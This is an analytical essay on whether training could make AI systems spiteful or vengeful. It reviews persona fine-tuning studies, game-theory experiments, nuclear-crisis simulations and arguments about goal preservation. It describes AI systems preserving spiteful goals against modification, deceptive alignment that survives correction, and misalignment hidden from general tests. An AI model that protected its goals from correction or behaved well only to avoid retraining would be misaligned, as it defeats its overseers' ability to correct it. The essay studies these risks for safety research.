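In people, dark traits tend to occur together. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler found that spitefulness had a correlation of 0.74 with psychopathy and 0.59 with sadism. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models show a similar pattern. They took questionnaires that psychologists use to measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and fine-tuned seven models to give the answers that score highest on one trait. The smallest training set had only 36 items. They then gave the models a different questionnaire, which scores all three traits from 1 to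 5.

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Training on any one trait raised all three, and psychopathy rose the most whichever trait the training targeted. The models seem to have learned to play a generally bad character more than a narcissist or a psychopath in particular. Training also changed their responses to moral dilemmas, not just questionnaires. In dilemmas where major moral theories agree that a harmful act is wrong, untrained models approved of the act about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for models trained on Machiavellian answers.

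Lulla and colleagues did not measure spite, but they did measure pleasure at other people's pain, on a scale where a lower score means more pleasure. The average fell from 4.64 to 2.39 after Machiavellian training, so the training also produced something close to sadism. Spitefulness is strongly correlated with psychopathy in people, so a spitefulness questionnaire would probably have shown a change too. But a model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how much it would give up to hurt someone.

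The bundles of traits found in models may also differ from those in people. Human traits may occur together because of shared genes, upbringing or a lack of empathy. A model learns which traits go together from text, where writers choose the combinations. Fictional villains are often vain, deceitful and cruel at once, so text may exaggerate how closely these traits are connected.

Vengefulness may not go along with a villain's other traits. Many stories have a hero who takes revenge but is otherwise honest and kind, and many respectable people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. A model could therefore learn vengefulness as part of a good character. If so, a test for malice would miss it, and training the model to be good might strengthen it. Few people admire general spite, so a model is more likely to gain or lose it together with a villain's other traits.

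*A Case for Model Persona Research*, a fuller version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's argument, acknowledges that the approach could fail. Reinforcement learning might push every system towards whatever traits earn the highest score, regardless of its starting persona. Very advanced systems might also have personas unlike anything in human writing. The paper still supports going ahead, arguing that current models resemble human characters and that nothing else researchers can study today seems much more likely to apply to later systems.

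### Whether the malice is shallow

Developers do not want malicious products, so they train against malice. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding the "evil" direction to OLMo-3 had much less effect after preference training than before it. Supervised fine-tuning had not weakened the effect, and the final stage of reinforcement learning weakened it only slightly further.

Other evidence suggests that a malicious persona is easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fully suppressed the misalignment with only 200 harmless examples. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to the helpful assistant users normally meet. One model, prompted to play a sadist, described the pleasure of breaking people. After the researchers pushed its activity towards the assistant,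 it replied that it was an AI and could not give advice on being more sadistic.

Models also do not seem to absorb human malice unchanged. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) bases the finding in its title on a survey about colleagues' behaviour, which models answered as if they were particular people. A model that is slow to see malice in others would have fewer reasons to take revenge, but its answers on behalf of a survey respondent may not match how it judges a rival in a negotiation.

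These findings suggest that pretraining on human text alone is unlikely to make a finished assistant openly cruel. They are less reassuring about traits the assistant doesn't show. The "evil" direction in OLMo-3 survived every stage of training, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training only changes how strongly it is expressed. If 200 examples can suppress a persona, a similarly small amount of bad training might bring it back.

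Ordinary tests can also miss incomplete suppression. *Knowingly Wrong* cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data. A vengeful persona hidden this way might appear only when somebody cheated the system in a way that resembled its training data.

Training against malice may also miss the traits that matter most in bargaining. A developer will penalise a chatbot that tells users they deserve to suffer, but may be pleased with a purchasing agent that punishes dishonest sellers. The developer may never check whether the agent punishes sellers to deter them or because it wants them to lose.

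### Changing what spreads

Tan and colleagues showed that developers can influence which traits a model carries over from its training data. Their method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In one test, they trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

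They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three cases, the models gave far fewer malicious answers to unrelated questions, although they still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, it also worked to describe an assistant whose code often has a subtle error, but a very similar instruction that did not mention errors failed to prevent the broad misalignment.

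Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction to be evil makes bad behaviour in the examples less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on its general character to change. The security-class version of the original experiment may have worked the same way. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, researchers at Anthropic have also used inoculation prompting to prevent the emergent misalignment that results from reward hacking.

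Tan and colleagues found that some prompts still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models, including "You write insecure code", which neither appeared in the training nor asked for malice. Inoculation can also make a model show a wanted trait less often when the training instruction is absent, because the model has partly learned to show the trait only when the instruction is present. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk found that varying the instruction's wording across examples reduced this problem but also suppressed the unwanted trait less.

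*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this leakage by leaving the instruction off clearly safe examples and training on them with a variety of ordinary prompts instead. Even when safe examples made up 5 per cent of the data, repeating them until they accounted for a quarter of the training examples reduced the leakage to about the level of a model trained on clean data.

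None of these experiments tried to prevent spite, but the developer with 600 records of retaliation could try the method. Putting "You enjoy hurting people who cheat you" before those records might let the agent learn how people negotiate without learning to take revenge. The side effects could be a problem here because customers write the agent's instructions, and one who told it to show no mercy to cheats might bring out the vengefulness the developer had tried to prevent.

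## What language models do as they become more capable

Even if training on human data makes a model vengeful, greater capability might make later models less so. Researchers have begun to test language models with the games that economists use to study people, in which players give up some of their winnings to be kind or take revenge. If intelligence removed vengefulness, more capable models should pay less to punish cheats when punishing earns them nothing. But a model may punish to make the cheat lose, to deter others, because it is imitating human players, or because of the wording of its instructions. Most of the games can't distinguish all of these explanations.

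### Cooperation across models and generations

In the standard version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on this game and 37 others. The models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner and differed only moderately in how many steps ahead they reasoned. They differed far more in ten games of cooperation, most of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma or of sharing a common fund. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time, while people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once. A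 model's ability to work out a game evidently doesn't determine whether it will cooperate.

Cooperation fell across successive OpenAI Mini models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small ones about 40 per cent. This last comparison is less reliable because how often a model cooperates depends heavily on its opponent, and the two groups faced different opponents. The small models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as always defecting, whereas the larger ones played only fixed strategies, and only once for each game and opponent. Affonso's trial counts for the two groups also add up to about 58,000, although the stated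 total is 51,906.

The last round is more informative than the average because every player knew that the game would end after ten rounds, and a player who defects in round 10 gains an extra point or two without any risk of punishment. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, which is what a player would do if it cooperated only for later rewards. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. It may value fairness for its own sake, and its written reasoning mentions fairness. But Affonso notes that such models may not have applied the reasoning that defection in the last round can't be punished, and they could also be imitating cooperative people.

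In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with no known last round, because every round had a fixed chance of being the last. With the payoffs above, a player who cheats an unforgiving partner gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in each later round, so cheating is a mistake if the players can expect more than one further round. They can expect about nine if the chance of ending is 10 per cent, three if it is 25 per cent, and a third of a round if it is 75 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85, 77 and 2 per cent of the time in these conditions, much as a selfish player should. The prompt had told the models to maximise their total score, so this is more evidence of Gemini's skill at following an instruction than of its own inclinations.

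GPT-4o Mini cooperated 88, 87 and 96 per cent of the time. This looks more like a misjudgement of the incentives than kindness towards its partners, because in one game with a 75 per cent chance of ending, its stated reason for cooperating was that doing so could build trust for later rounds.

Affonso also tested these two models, and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 28.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o Mini 50.3 per cent. The games, opponents and prompts were different, and these changed Gemini's cooperation rate by 57 percentage points, more than the rise from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash.

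### Whether models hold grudges

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects after being cheated may be taking revenge, but defecting also earns more in that round than cooperating would, so retaliation is weak evidence of vengefulness.

Affonso compared how often models cooperated after their opponent had cooperated and after it had defected. The rates were 92.8 and 4.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 83.6 and 0.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after a defection. But these rates don't distinguish a grudge from simply copying the opponent's last move, which also means never cooperating straight after a defection but cooperating again as soon as the opponent does. To detect a grudge, we would need to know what a model does after an opponent that once defected has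 gone back to cooperating. Affonso's rates for cooperation after cooperation mix those rounds with rounds in which nobody had ever defected. Affonso also applies the labels inconsistently, classing GPT-4.1 as a milder "strict reciprocator" although it cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

How often the models forgave in the tournaments depended on their opponents. When GPT-4o Mini had cooperated and its opponent had defected, it cooperated again 15.5 per cent of the time in a tournament of mostly classic fixed strategies, but 47.3 per cent of the time in one of mostly language models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 3.4 and 9.1 per cent. It also forgave more often, 11 per cent of the time, when Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a player that moved at random. A sensible player would forgive more in both settings, because a random defection is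 no sign of hostility and another language model may well return to cooperating. The models therefore seem to have adjusted to their opponents more than they followed a fixed tendency to retaliate, though each tournament ran only once.

Claude 3 Haiku forgave 62.6 per cent of the time in the tournament of language models, while Affonso reports 4.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Anthropic's models have become less forgiving. Affonso's figure includes rounds after both players had defected, when there is less to forgive and less hope of cooperation, and the two models faced different opponents.

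### Paying to punish

Punishment is better evidence when the punisher has to give something up to inflict it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the common-fund game, or public goods game, that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities. Four players get 20 tokens each in each of ten rounds, and every token put in the fund returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6, while the group gains 0.6. In the version with punishment, players can then pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player, who will not learn who did it.

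Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. The table gives each size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. "Targeting" is how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it had contributed, so a positive number means the models punished generous players more. "Retaliation" is the correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

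| Size | Last contribution, no punishment | Last contribution, with punishment | Targeting, all rounds | Targeting, round 1 | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

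The chance to punish raised last-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15 among people in the Swiss city of St. Gallen, but lowered them slightly among models of every size. Three of the middle-sized models mostly punished the generous, as people in some cities often did, and only the largest model clearly punished those who gave little. These results do not establish that greater capability shifts punishment from the generous to those who give little, because the smaller sizes follow no trend and Teo warns that the targeting figures also changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt.

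These figures also don't show that the middle-sized models were spiteful, because confusion could produce the same results. Some of these models punished generous players heavily in the first round, before anyone had done anything to them. Teo calls this reflexive, though the 7-billion-parameter model did the opposite in that round. A weak model may write larger numbers next to players who contributed larger numbers. In the data, that would look like hostility to generosity, and it would disappear as models became more capable and stopped making the mistake.

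The near absence of retaliation is also limited evidence. Teo's punishment prompt, as printed, lists what everyone has just contributed, but not whether anyone has punished the player. If the models saw nothing else at that point, they could not retaliate.

Another problem is that the models answered in free text, and when Teo's program could not find a number in an answer, it recorded that the model had punished nobody. Teo therefore treats the total amount of punishment as a lower bound, but thinks the targeting and retaliation figures are mostly unaffected. If such failures were common, I would expect the false zeros to pull both figures towards zero. Models that follow formatting instructions badly would also appear more peaceful than they were.

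Teo also called the same penalty a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". Harsher names did not consistently raise or lower contributions. For the largest model, the average contribution in the last round was 7.98 tokens with "punishment" and 5.49 with "fee". Since the penalty was identical, a difference this large is a reason for caution about all the other differences in the study.

### Punishing unfairness to someone else

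In a third-party punishment game, an observer sees one player treat another unfairly and can pay to punish that player, even though the observer was not harmed. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave this game to 1,017 people and to 1,017 simulated participants for each of four models. One player divided 30 points with another, either equally or in its own favour, keeping at most 20. The observer had 10 points and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. Each encounter involved new, anonymous players, so punishing could not protect the observer later.

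The models punished more than people did. The estimated odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models tended to accept an even split and punish anything worse, even a split of 16 to 14. The cost of punishing also affected their decisions less.

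This behaviour may not show a preference for punishment as an end in itself, even though the design removes most of the instrumental reasons to punish. Each simulated participant had a profile copied from a real person, including age, gender and sensitivity to injustice, so the models were partly predicting what such people would do. Without the profiles, the models behaved less like people. Losing points may also matter little to a model that has nothing to spend them on, in which case punishing regardless of the points lost would not indicate unusual outrage.

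Liu and colleagues also asked the models and the people how they felt. Being asked made them punish more, and the effect was larger in every model except o3-mini than in people. Liu and colleagues conclude that something like emotion guides the models' choices, and argue that patterns inherited from training text can't explain the result. I don't think that follows, because a model could have learned from text that people who say they are angry usually go on to punish. Once the model has written that it is angry, it produces its decision from text that includes that statement. The experiment is better evidence that adding a question with no bearing on the payoffs can make a model more punitive.

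DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They were more sensitive to the cost of punishing than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), by Li and Shirado, found that reasoning models contribute less in public goods games. Training a model to reason may therefore make it give more weight to its own payoff. That could reduce wasteful punishment, but it would also reduce generosity, and giving more weight to its own payoff doesn't show that a model is spiteful.

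*neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy in language models, describes behaviour that looks more like spite. Qwen-3-30B cooperated at first, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. This is only one exchange, and the model may have been trying to hurt the opponent, finish ahead of it or discourage another aggressive move. Testing whether the model would still give up points to do the same harm after the last round, with no ranking to improve, would help to separate these motives.

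### Bargaining, risk and threats

In the ultimatum game, where a refused offer leaves both players with nothing, Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum, close to the human average of 40. Such an offer may come from fairness or from fear of a refusal. A refusal is stronger evidence of spite, because the player who refuses also gives up their own share. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) reports that only 66 of the 130 negotiations that reached the final round ended in a deal, and suggests "irrational spitefulness" as a possible reason for the models' poor bargaining. But a model might also refuse a final offer because it failed to notice that no more offers were coming.

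Affonso also had each model and its opponent simultaneously demand a share of a sum. If the two demands added up to more than the sum, neither got anything. The models' average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent and had no clear relation to how much they cooperated in other games, so a developer can't learn how a model will bargain by testing whether it cooperates.

Twenty of the 25 models scored very low on risk-taking, and Affonso thinks this may be because training discourages extreme outputs. The score comes from games of chicken, where swerving could reflect an aversion to risk, a prediction that the other player will go straight or an aversion to harming anyone. A test of risk-seeking in the strict sense would offer a choice between a gamble with stated odds and a guaranteed amount equal to the gamble's average value.

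Simulated crises come closer to testing readiness to carry out threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. In most games, each model used tactical nuclear weapons. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

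GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline it was restrained and lost every time, but when a scenario set a deadline it won three-quarters of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, though both times the simulation's random accidents had made its chosen action more extreme. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game.

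These results are a reason for alarm about letting models advise in a crisis, but they are weak evidence of readiness to carry out threats, because escalation could still bring victory. Every game also had a winner and a loser, which gave a losing player little reason to concede. Gemini referred to the "rationality of irrationality" and described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, so it may have been applying ideas about nuclear strategy from its training text. In a better test, a model would threaten an opponent, the opponent would refuse to give in, and the model would then choose whether to carry out the threat, knowing that doing so would leave it worse off and that no further moves would follow. Payne's three models also date from roughly the same period, so the games can't show whether more capable models escalate more or less.

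### Why newer models don't isolate intelligence

Developers usually change several things at once between one generation of models and the next: the size of the model, the text it learns from, the examples of good behaviour and the rules for rewarding it. Any of these could change how a model treats someone who cheats, so a difference between generations may not be due to intelligence alone.

Cooperation fell by about 22 percentage points a generation in OpenAI's Mini models and rose by about 24 in Google's Flash models. These trends don't show whether greater capability by itself raises or lowers cooperation, because both possibilities fit the data. If capability adds 10 points a generation, then OpenAI's other changes took away 32 points and Google's added 14. If capability takes away 10 points, then OpenAI's other changes took away 12 and Google's added 34. The opposite trends do rule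 out capability pushing every model in one direction so strongly that training can't reverse it.

Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. This makes training a likely cause, but the finding can't separate training from everything else a developer does. Comparing two models of similar size doesn't solve the problem either. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 differ little in size, but R1 was trained to reason, which is meant to make a model more capable, so training and capability again change together.

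Teo's study is a better test, because all its models come from one family. It also compares "base" models, which have had only pretraining, with versions tuned to follow instructions. In the first round of the public goods game, the tuned models contributed clearly more, while size had no detectable effect. In later rounds, larger models contributed somewhat less, but tuning still had a larger effect than size.

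Larger models responded more strongly to others. When Teo told the models what the other players would contribute on average, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each extra token from the others, depending on the randomness setting, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model contributed 0.12 to 0.23 more. The more able truck drivers in an earlier study likewise responded more to how a partner had treated them. Greater capability may make a model better at returning both kindness and unkindness without making it wish anyone well or ill. But the largest model in Teo's study is far less capable than the leading systems, and the trend might not continue.

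### An experiment that would separate the two

To isolate the effect of capability, a developer could train models of several sizes with the same text, examples and rewards. The developer could also vary how long each trained model reasons before answering, which changes what the model can work out but requires no further training.

To isolate the effect of training, the developer could make copies of one model and train each copy differently. One might learn from people who retaliate against cheats and another from people who forgive them. A third could practise negotiating to raise its own score, and a fourth to outrank its rivals. Extra training can also change ability, so the developer should compare only copies that do equally well on reasoning tests and can explain the rules of the game. Repeating this with four model sizes would produce 16 models.

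All the models could then play a game from Li and Shirado's study. Two players start with 100 points each, and each can give the other 50, which is doubled. Suppose the model gives and its partner doesn't, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner. If it understands the choice and has no other reason to punish, it will do so only if its spite towards cheats is above 0.2 in the earlier notation.

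The points need to be worth something, so the model should be able to exchange the points it keeps for help with a later task. The developer should record unreadable answers separately from decisions not to punish. Varying one detail at a time would help show why a model gives up points to punish.

| Possible reason for paying | Change that should reduce punishment |
|---|---|
| It wants cheats to lose | A fault, not the partner, stopped the gift |
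| It wants to deter cheating | Nobody will see the punishment or play again |
| It imitates people | The prompt reports that earlier players rarely punished |
| It reacts to wording | A neutral word replaces "punish" |

A model could have several of these reasons at once, and one that punishes to deter would also spare a partner who was not at fault. The most informative case is therefore a model that keeps paying to punish its partner in secret, regardless of the wording or what other players did, but stops when it learns the partner is innocent. If it kept paying even then, it might be generally spiteful. More capable models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested, so the developer should hide some of these choices inside longer, ordinary tasks.

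If this kind of punishment became rarer with size under all four kinds of training, that would be good evidence that capability weakens vengefulness. If its frequency differed between kinds of training but not between sizes, training would be the better explanation. Capability might also strengthen what the training taught, so that larger models punished more if they had learned from people who retaliate and less if they had learned from people who forgive. An average over all 16 models could then show no trend, even though size affected punishment in every group.

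## Whether such traits would last, and what that means for work done now

Suppose training has made a system spiteful or risk-seeking. Its developers will probably keep training it, and it or its successors will become more capable. If the trait disappears during that process, the harm is limited to what the system does before then. If it lasts, a careless choice of training data today could affect how a much more powerful system treats its rivals.

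### Why an agent would keep its spite

Omohundro argues, and Bostrom agrees, that an AI would protect its final goals because it would judge any change to them by the goals it already has. The same reasoning applies to spite.

An agent with a spite of 0.5, for example, values an outcome at its own earnings minus half its rival's. It expects to earn 50 while its rival earns 20, which it values at 50 − 10 = 40. Someone offers to remove its spite, after which the two would cooperate and earn 60 each. By its present preferences, that outcome is worth only 60 − 30 = 30, so it refuses, although it would earn more.

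It would accept if cooperation brought it 70 and its rival 40, an outcome it values at 50. Bostrom allows for such cases, in which an agent gains by changing goals that others can see, and Miller and colleagues think they could be common in bargaining. Bostrom also mentions that an agent might delete part of its goals if that part was unlikely to be worth the storage it took up. This could in principle remove the vengefulness of an agent that nobody ever wrongs, though a wish to hurt cheats probably takes up very little space. An agent may also want to have certain goals, such as compassion, and change itself to acquire them.

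The same reasoning applies to a taste for risk. An agent that values half a prize at only a quarter of the whole will not want a successor that readily settles for half. The reasoning doesn't apply to habits, because an agent that punishes out of habit loses nothing it wants by stopping. Macé and colleagues concentrate on spite because they expect preferences to be "stickier" than the rest of an agent's behaviour, so a change to preferences might last even if developers had failed to give the agent the goals they intended.

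### Whether a rational agent has to protect its goals

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires this. Suppose an agent gives up its spite on Monday and passes up an easy chance to hurt its rival on Tuesday. By Tuesday it no longer has the goal that hurting the rival would have served. They conclude that the agent never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time.

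A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at the moment she makes that choice, because she still wants a blue wall and needs to keep the goal to get one.

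Much of the disagreement depends on how an agent evaluates its future. If it judges the whole future by what it wants now, it will protect its spite. If it judges each moment by what it will want at that moment, it has no reason to protect its spite but, as another commenter points out, it does have a reason to switch immediately to goals that are trivially easy to satisfy. The commenter expects developers to build the first kind of agent, because people are roughly like this and current AI systems seem to be too. Southan finds this plausible, and says the paper's claim is only that rationality alone doesn't guarantee that agents will judge the future by their present goals.

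The argument for persistence also assumes that the agent has a settled goal to protect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* questions whether intelligent agents are organised around one overriding goal. People have many different drives, and the text used to train language models expresses many conflicting values. Suppose a system wants to hurt cheats but also wants to be fair and to keep its customers. It has no single standard for deciding which of these desires to preserve. Its fairness might lead it to give up its vengefulness, or it might come to regard vengeance as part of fairness.

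During training, the developer makes the changes to the system. A system can protect its spite from further training only if it understands that it is being trained and can behave so as to avoid correction. Until it can do both, training can alter its spite as easily as anything else it has learned.

### How early motives could become a final goal

Macé and colleagues describe two ways training might produce a final goal. In one, which they call high path dependence, the order of events matters. A system begins with a loose collection of motives that help it score well, such as pleasing users or hurting whoever cheats it. Some of these later settle into a fairly coherent goal. Once the system understands its training, it concludes that it can best serve this goal by scoring highly until its developers release it. Further training then rewards its good behaviour but does little to change the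 goal behind it, so developers have to prevent spite before the motives settle.

To do this, they must predict which motives a training process will produce, and whether the resulting goal will be more or less spiteful. Nobody can yet do either reliably. For example, a system trained in tournaments might learn both to seek computing power and to lower its rivals' scores. Its final goal might include both, or it might work out that hurting rivals was only ever a way to get computing power, and drop that motive. Macé and colleagues say they would consider abandoning this approach if motives for harming others never turned into a final preference for harm.

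If path dependence is low, a model's early motives don't affect its final goal. That goal depends on what scores best in training and on the model's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to learn one solution over another that scores equally well. A system rewarded for winning tournaments might come to want its rivals to fail, whatever it had learned first. Developers could then make spite less likely by reducing the total amount of adversarial training, and the timing of that training would not matter.

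This approach fails if the inductive biases favour deceptive alignment, in which a system with some other goal behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. Such a system could score equally well whether it wanted to make paperclips or ruin its rivals, so a better scoring rule would not determine its goal. Macé and colleagues add that a goal learned in training must carry over to new situations as the developers intended.

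Developers could get some idea of how much order matters by giving copies of a model the same lessons in different orders. Half the copies would compete in tournaments and then work on shared projects, and the other half would do the projects first. If the two groups differed in how much they would later give up to hurt a stranger, order would matter. But the result might not apply to a system that understood its training and was trying to influence it.

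### What happens to traits in later training

Recent experiments on language models show how later training changes the expression of traits, but they don't directly test whether spite would survive it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced an "evil" direction in a model's internal activity back to the start of pretraining and measured how much it changed. On a scale where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, the earliest version scored only about 0.3 against the version at the end of pretraining, but it still worked on the finished model. They found a broadly similar pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B, which was trained on a different mix of text.

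The persistence of this direction supports the idea that early learning lasts, but the direction reflects the model's ability to portray an evil character, which any model trained on enough stories about villains will probably have. Its persistence doesn't show whether a model that had actually become malicious would remain so.

Later training can also affect some traits much more than others. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), the effects of giving models different personas generally kept their direction through later training, but their average strength afterward was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the original level, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three tasks. The study was not about spite, but it suggests that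 developers can't rely on a general measure of a model's character to determine how one trait has changed.

Other evidence suggests traits can shift. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports that further pretraining on text from different fields changed models' measured personalities, and tries to trace the changes to features of the text, such as how many sentences give commands. But measured personality may not predict behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a gap between how models describe themselves and what they do. It also describes how each training stage contributes to their traits as "underexplored".

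In a more direct test, a developer would make one of two copies of a model vengeful, then give both the same ordinary training to make them more capable. At each stage, the developer would give them a secret, final chance to punish a cheat at a loss to themselves. If the difference between the copies disappeared, the developer should also test them in situations like the ones that made that copy vengeful, because harmless training can hide a bad trait from general tests without removing it.

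### The dangerous period before the remedies work

Even if very intelligent systems would eventually give up their spite, less capable ones might first start a catastrophic war that did permanent damage. Clifton and colleagues worry that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they could inspect an opponent's inner workings, build a successor to carry out a treaty, or examine their own reasoning well enough to see a conflict coming. Until then, they might be little better than people at solving the problems of secrecy and broken promises. Spite would then reduce the range of settlements both sides would accept when they were least able to find one.

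Even systems that could develop these remedies might lose too much by waiting for them. Suppose A and B are equally strong and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize in a war, whoever won, so that fighting now is worth 0.4 to A. A could spend a year redesigning itself so that B could verify its promises, but B would grow stronger in that year, and A's chance of winning would fall to 30 per cent. A settlement within the bargaining range would then give A between 0.2 and 0.4, so even the best one would be worth no more to A than fighting immediately.

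Clifton and colleagues point out that partial progress in making commitments credible could also increase the total losses from conflict, because agents may be emboldened to commit to carrying out threats more often. Perfect transparency might prevent most of these losses, but AI systems would first have to get through a stage where commitments are only partly credible.

### Whether the work can wait

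The simplest reason to wait is that later AI systems could do the work better. If developers succeed in building trustworthy assistants, those assistants could study bargaining far faster than people can. This is a good reason to postpone difficult theoretical questions, such as what makes a demand fair. It is a weaker reason to postpone decisions about training, because developers are already making them, and those decisions will shape the assistants. An assistant that had learned that cheats deserve to suffer might give bad advice about how its successors should treat cheats.

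Some people would instead leave spite to general work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. If nobody wants a system to be spiteful, its spite is a form of misalignment, and successful alignment would remove it. But Macé and colleagues think preventing spite would matter most if alignment failed. A misaligned system that wanted only paperclips might settle with its rivals, but it might refuse if it also wanted to ruin them. Successful alignment would not always be enough either, since a system that faithfully served a vengeful owner could be as dangerous to negotiate with as one that was vengeful itself.

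A harder objection to this reply is that if developers can't give a system the goals they want, there is little reason to think they can control whether it is spiteful. The best answer is that they may be able to influence a broad feature of its goals without predicting them in detail. Someone watching human evolution could hardly have predicted that people would want to collect stamps, but could have seen that competition would sometimes make them want to harm their rivals. Similarly, a developer who stops ranking systems against each other removes a reason for them to lower each other's scores, whatever else they end up wanting.

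That answer depends on the developer acting before the system starts behaving well for strategic reasons. It also assumes that a tendency to lower rivals' scores in training could grow into a general wish to frustrate others. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in misaligned systems. They still think the possibility deserves some of their organisation's effort, because current knowledge doesn't rule it out and some of the measures could require few resources. The work would become less important if developers proved unlikely to use training that favours spite.

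### What developers could change now

Besides selecting systems by absolute scores and filtering the data they imitate, Macé and colleagues propose rewarding systems for benefiting others.

The two firms in the earlier example show why such a reward would need to be combined with absolute scoring. Without a reward, a visibly spiteful firm earned slightly more against a selfish one than another selfish firm would have. Suppose the developer adds a quarter of the other firm's profit to each firm's score. The visibly spiteful firm now scores 0.1996, while two selfish firms score 0.2000 each, so spite no longer has an advantage. But if the developer keeps whichever firm scores higher, a hidden spiteful firm still wins, by 0.1986 to 0.1959, because the reward reduces the gap between the two firms' scores by only a quarter.

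Macé and colleagues also recommend deliberately searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful behaviour in them. This could expose harsh punishments that ordinary training never triggers. Deciding what to penalise is difficult because people may want AI systems to punish cheats in moderation. A developer who penalised all punishment could leave a system unable to deter anyone. Developers would also be unlikely to adopt these changes without evidence that their systems would not become much less competitive.

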